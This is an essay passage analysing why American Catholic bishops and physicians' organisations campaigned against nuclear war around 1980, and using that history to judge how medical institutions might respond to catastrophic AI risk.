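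In December 1965 the Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et spes* condemned the destruction of whole cities. The World Council of Churches, which represents Protestant and Orthodox Christians, had said much the same four years earlier. But Time reports that American bishops, along with European ones, had used their influence to persuade the Vatican Council to accept deterrence, if grudgingly.

The bishops' 1976 statement ruled out even threatening civilians, a position they partly retreated from in 1983. The nuclear passage was a single paragraph in a letter that also dealt with farm workers, housing, crime, racial discrimination and pornography. If strict doctrine produced action, the major effort should have come in 1976. Some bishops told Time that they had taken provocative positions on other issues for decades without attracting much notice, so part of the contrast may reflect differences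 in press coverage.

Changes in Catholic teaching explain some of the delay. The American bishops relied heavily on the Second Vatican Council in their 1983 letter on nuclear war, so they could hardly have written the same letter in 1955. But the letter came 18 years after the council ended, and changes in Catholic teaching don't explain why doctors also did little before 1980.

### Danger, leaders and organizers

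The broadest explanation is that the danger seemed to grow. An old PSR editorial republished by IPPNW (2023) cites a change in nuclear strategy, the war in Afghanistan and a rapid rise in weapons spending. In December 1979, the month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe. Reagan's campaign rhetoric then alarmed many bishops, according to Time. Officials spoke of surviving a nuclear war, and the bishops' 1982 draft called for "clear public resistance" to such ideas, Christianity Today reported. According to the social history, medical activism usually followed government policies that made war seem more likely, and the return of civil defense planning provoked doctors in particular.

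Catholics, Methodists and internists all lived through these events, so the events could explain why all three groups acted. That is a big advantage over explanations that apply to only one group. The dates also fit fairly well, though Caldicott had begun to revive PSR before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Cardinal Krol had testified against nuclear weapons in 1979.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was probably more dangerous than any time in the 1980s. John XXIII published his encyclical six months later, and the test ban followed that summer, but American bishops and medical societies produced nothing like their later statements. Perhaps the crisis was too short for them to respond. It ended in less than two weeks, while Bernardin's committee needed about 19 months to circulate a first draft. Reagan's buildup was going to last for years, which gave slow institutions enough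 time.

The leaders of the American church had also changed. Archbishop John Roach of St. Paul, who chose Bernardin's committee, said he had tried to absorb "the mind and spirit of the council". Time describes an older generation of Catholics, many from immigrant families, who tried to prove their loyalty in a mostly Protestant country. The bishops backed American foreign policy until 1971, when they called for an end to the Vietnam War, and one senior Vatican official thought many of them were making up for having spoken too late. The Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision pushed them further into politics. Time quotes Bernardin's view that anyone who strongly opposes abortion "cannot remain indifferent to nuclear warfare".

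This helps explain why bishops in 1980 gave more weight to the council's words than bishops in 1965 had. But it has the weakness that Benford found in framing research, because journalists looked for causes in the bishops' past after the bishops had acted. Krol, the leading figure among the older churchmen, is a counterexample, since he supported a freeze as firmly as the younger ones did. And even if Vatican II influenced Archbishop Roach, it can't have had much effect on the College's internists.

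Somebody also had to put the issue on the agenda. Pax Christi USA's *40 years of the challenge of peace* (2023) says that Thomas Gumbleton and other Pax Christi bishops proposed the 1983 letter, and that the final text combined drafts from Pax Christi's disarmament commission and the staff of the bishops' conference. That probably gives Pax Christi too much credit, because Bernardin's committee and the White House had a large influence on the wording. But 57 bishops belonged to Pax Christi, nearly a quarter of the number who voted in Chicago, so they could raise the subject from inside. Caldicott did similar work among doctors.

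Ordinary people's fear seems to have mattered more as the bishops' work went on. The bishops authorized their committee in November 1980, before most of the freeze campaign, and according to Time, the later wave of protest strengthened their commitment. A Catholic who was 12 at the time recalled in a Catholic Review article that "the bishops heard people's fear and responded".

Events since the Cold War support the view that the teachings were not enough on their own to produce action. Lee and colleagues consider the risk of nuclear war higher than at any time since the Cold War, yet they write that most physicians today don't see reducing it as part of their job. In 2023, the medical editors' appeal ran in 137 journals around the world. None of them was Japanese, which Matsubara (2023) noted with dismay in *Raising Our Voices against Nuclear War*. The reason may be mundane, such as language,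 but if the memory of Hiroshima were enough to move a profession to act, Japanese journals should have been among the first to publish the appeal.

### What fit adds

Mission fit most likely reduces the time and internal conflict it takes an institution to agree on a position, once something else has made the issue urgent. In 1980 the Catholic bishops didn't have to debate whether a government may destroy a city, because a council had already settled that, and they could spend their time on first use and deterrence. The College could present prevention as something doctors had always believed in. An institution without such teachings would have had to argue about whether nuclear war was its concern at all.

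A group could simply endorse the nuclear freeze even if the issue didn't fit its mission. Vermont's town meetings had no doctrine of war, but they backed the freeze in March 1982, a month before the College published its paper. A town meeting couldn't easily have spent more than two years on a detailed moral judgment while the White House objected, and fit with a group's mission probably mattered most for work of that kind.

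### Judging AI after four years

ChatGPT made AI a mass public concern four years ago. Four years after Hiroshima, physicians were partners in the government's civil defense planning, as Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *JAMA study calls for medical organizations to unite* describes, and PSR would not be founded for another 12 years. An observer in 1949 could easily have concluded that medicine would never campaign against nuclear weapons. The AMA's lack of a position on catastrophic AI risk in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the issue fits medicine badly. Similarly, Pope Leo's encyclical is a poor guide to what American bishops will do, since John XXIII demanded a ban on nuclear weapons 20 years before their predecessors wrote their letter.

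"It's too early to tell" needs a time limit, or it can excuse silence forever. If institutions respond to dangers that fit their missions, as described, they should act fairly soon after such a danger becomes urgent and stays urgent. The AMA passed its nuclear resolution two years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. If the alarm of September 2026 lasts and the AMA still has said nothing about AI-designed pathogens by late 2028, that would be real evidence that the issue fits its mission poorly, or that other interests were strong enough to override a good fit.

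Doctors might also respond to AI as they first responded to the bomb, by preparing for casualties. They could ask for vaccine stockpiles, better outbreak surveillance and spare hospital capacity, which would help much more in a pandemic than packaged hospitals would have helped after a thermonuclear attack. Because such preparations work, doctors would have less reason to conclude that prevention is the only answer or to ask AI companies to slow down.
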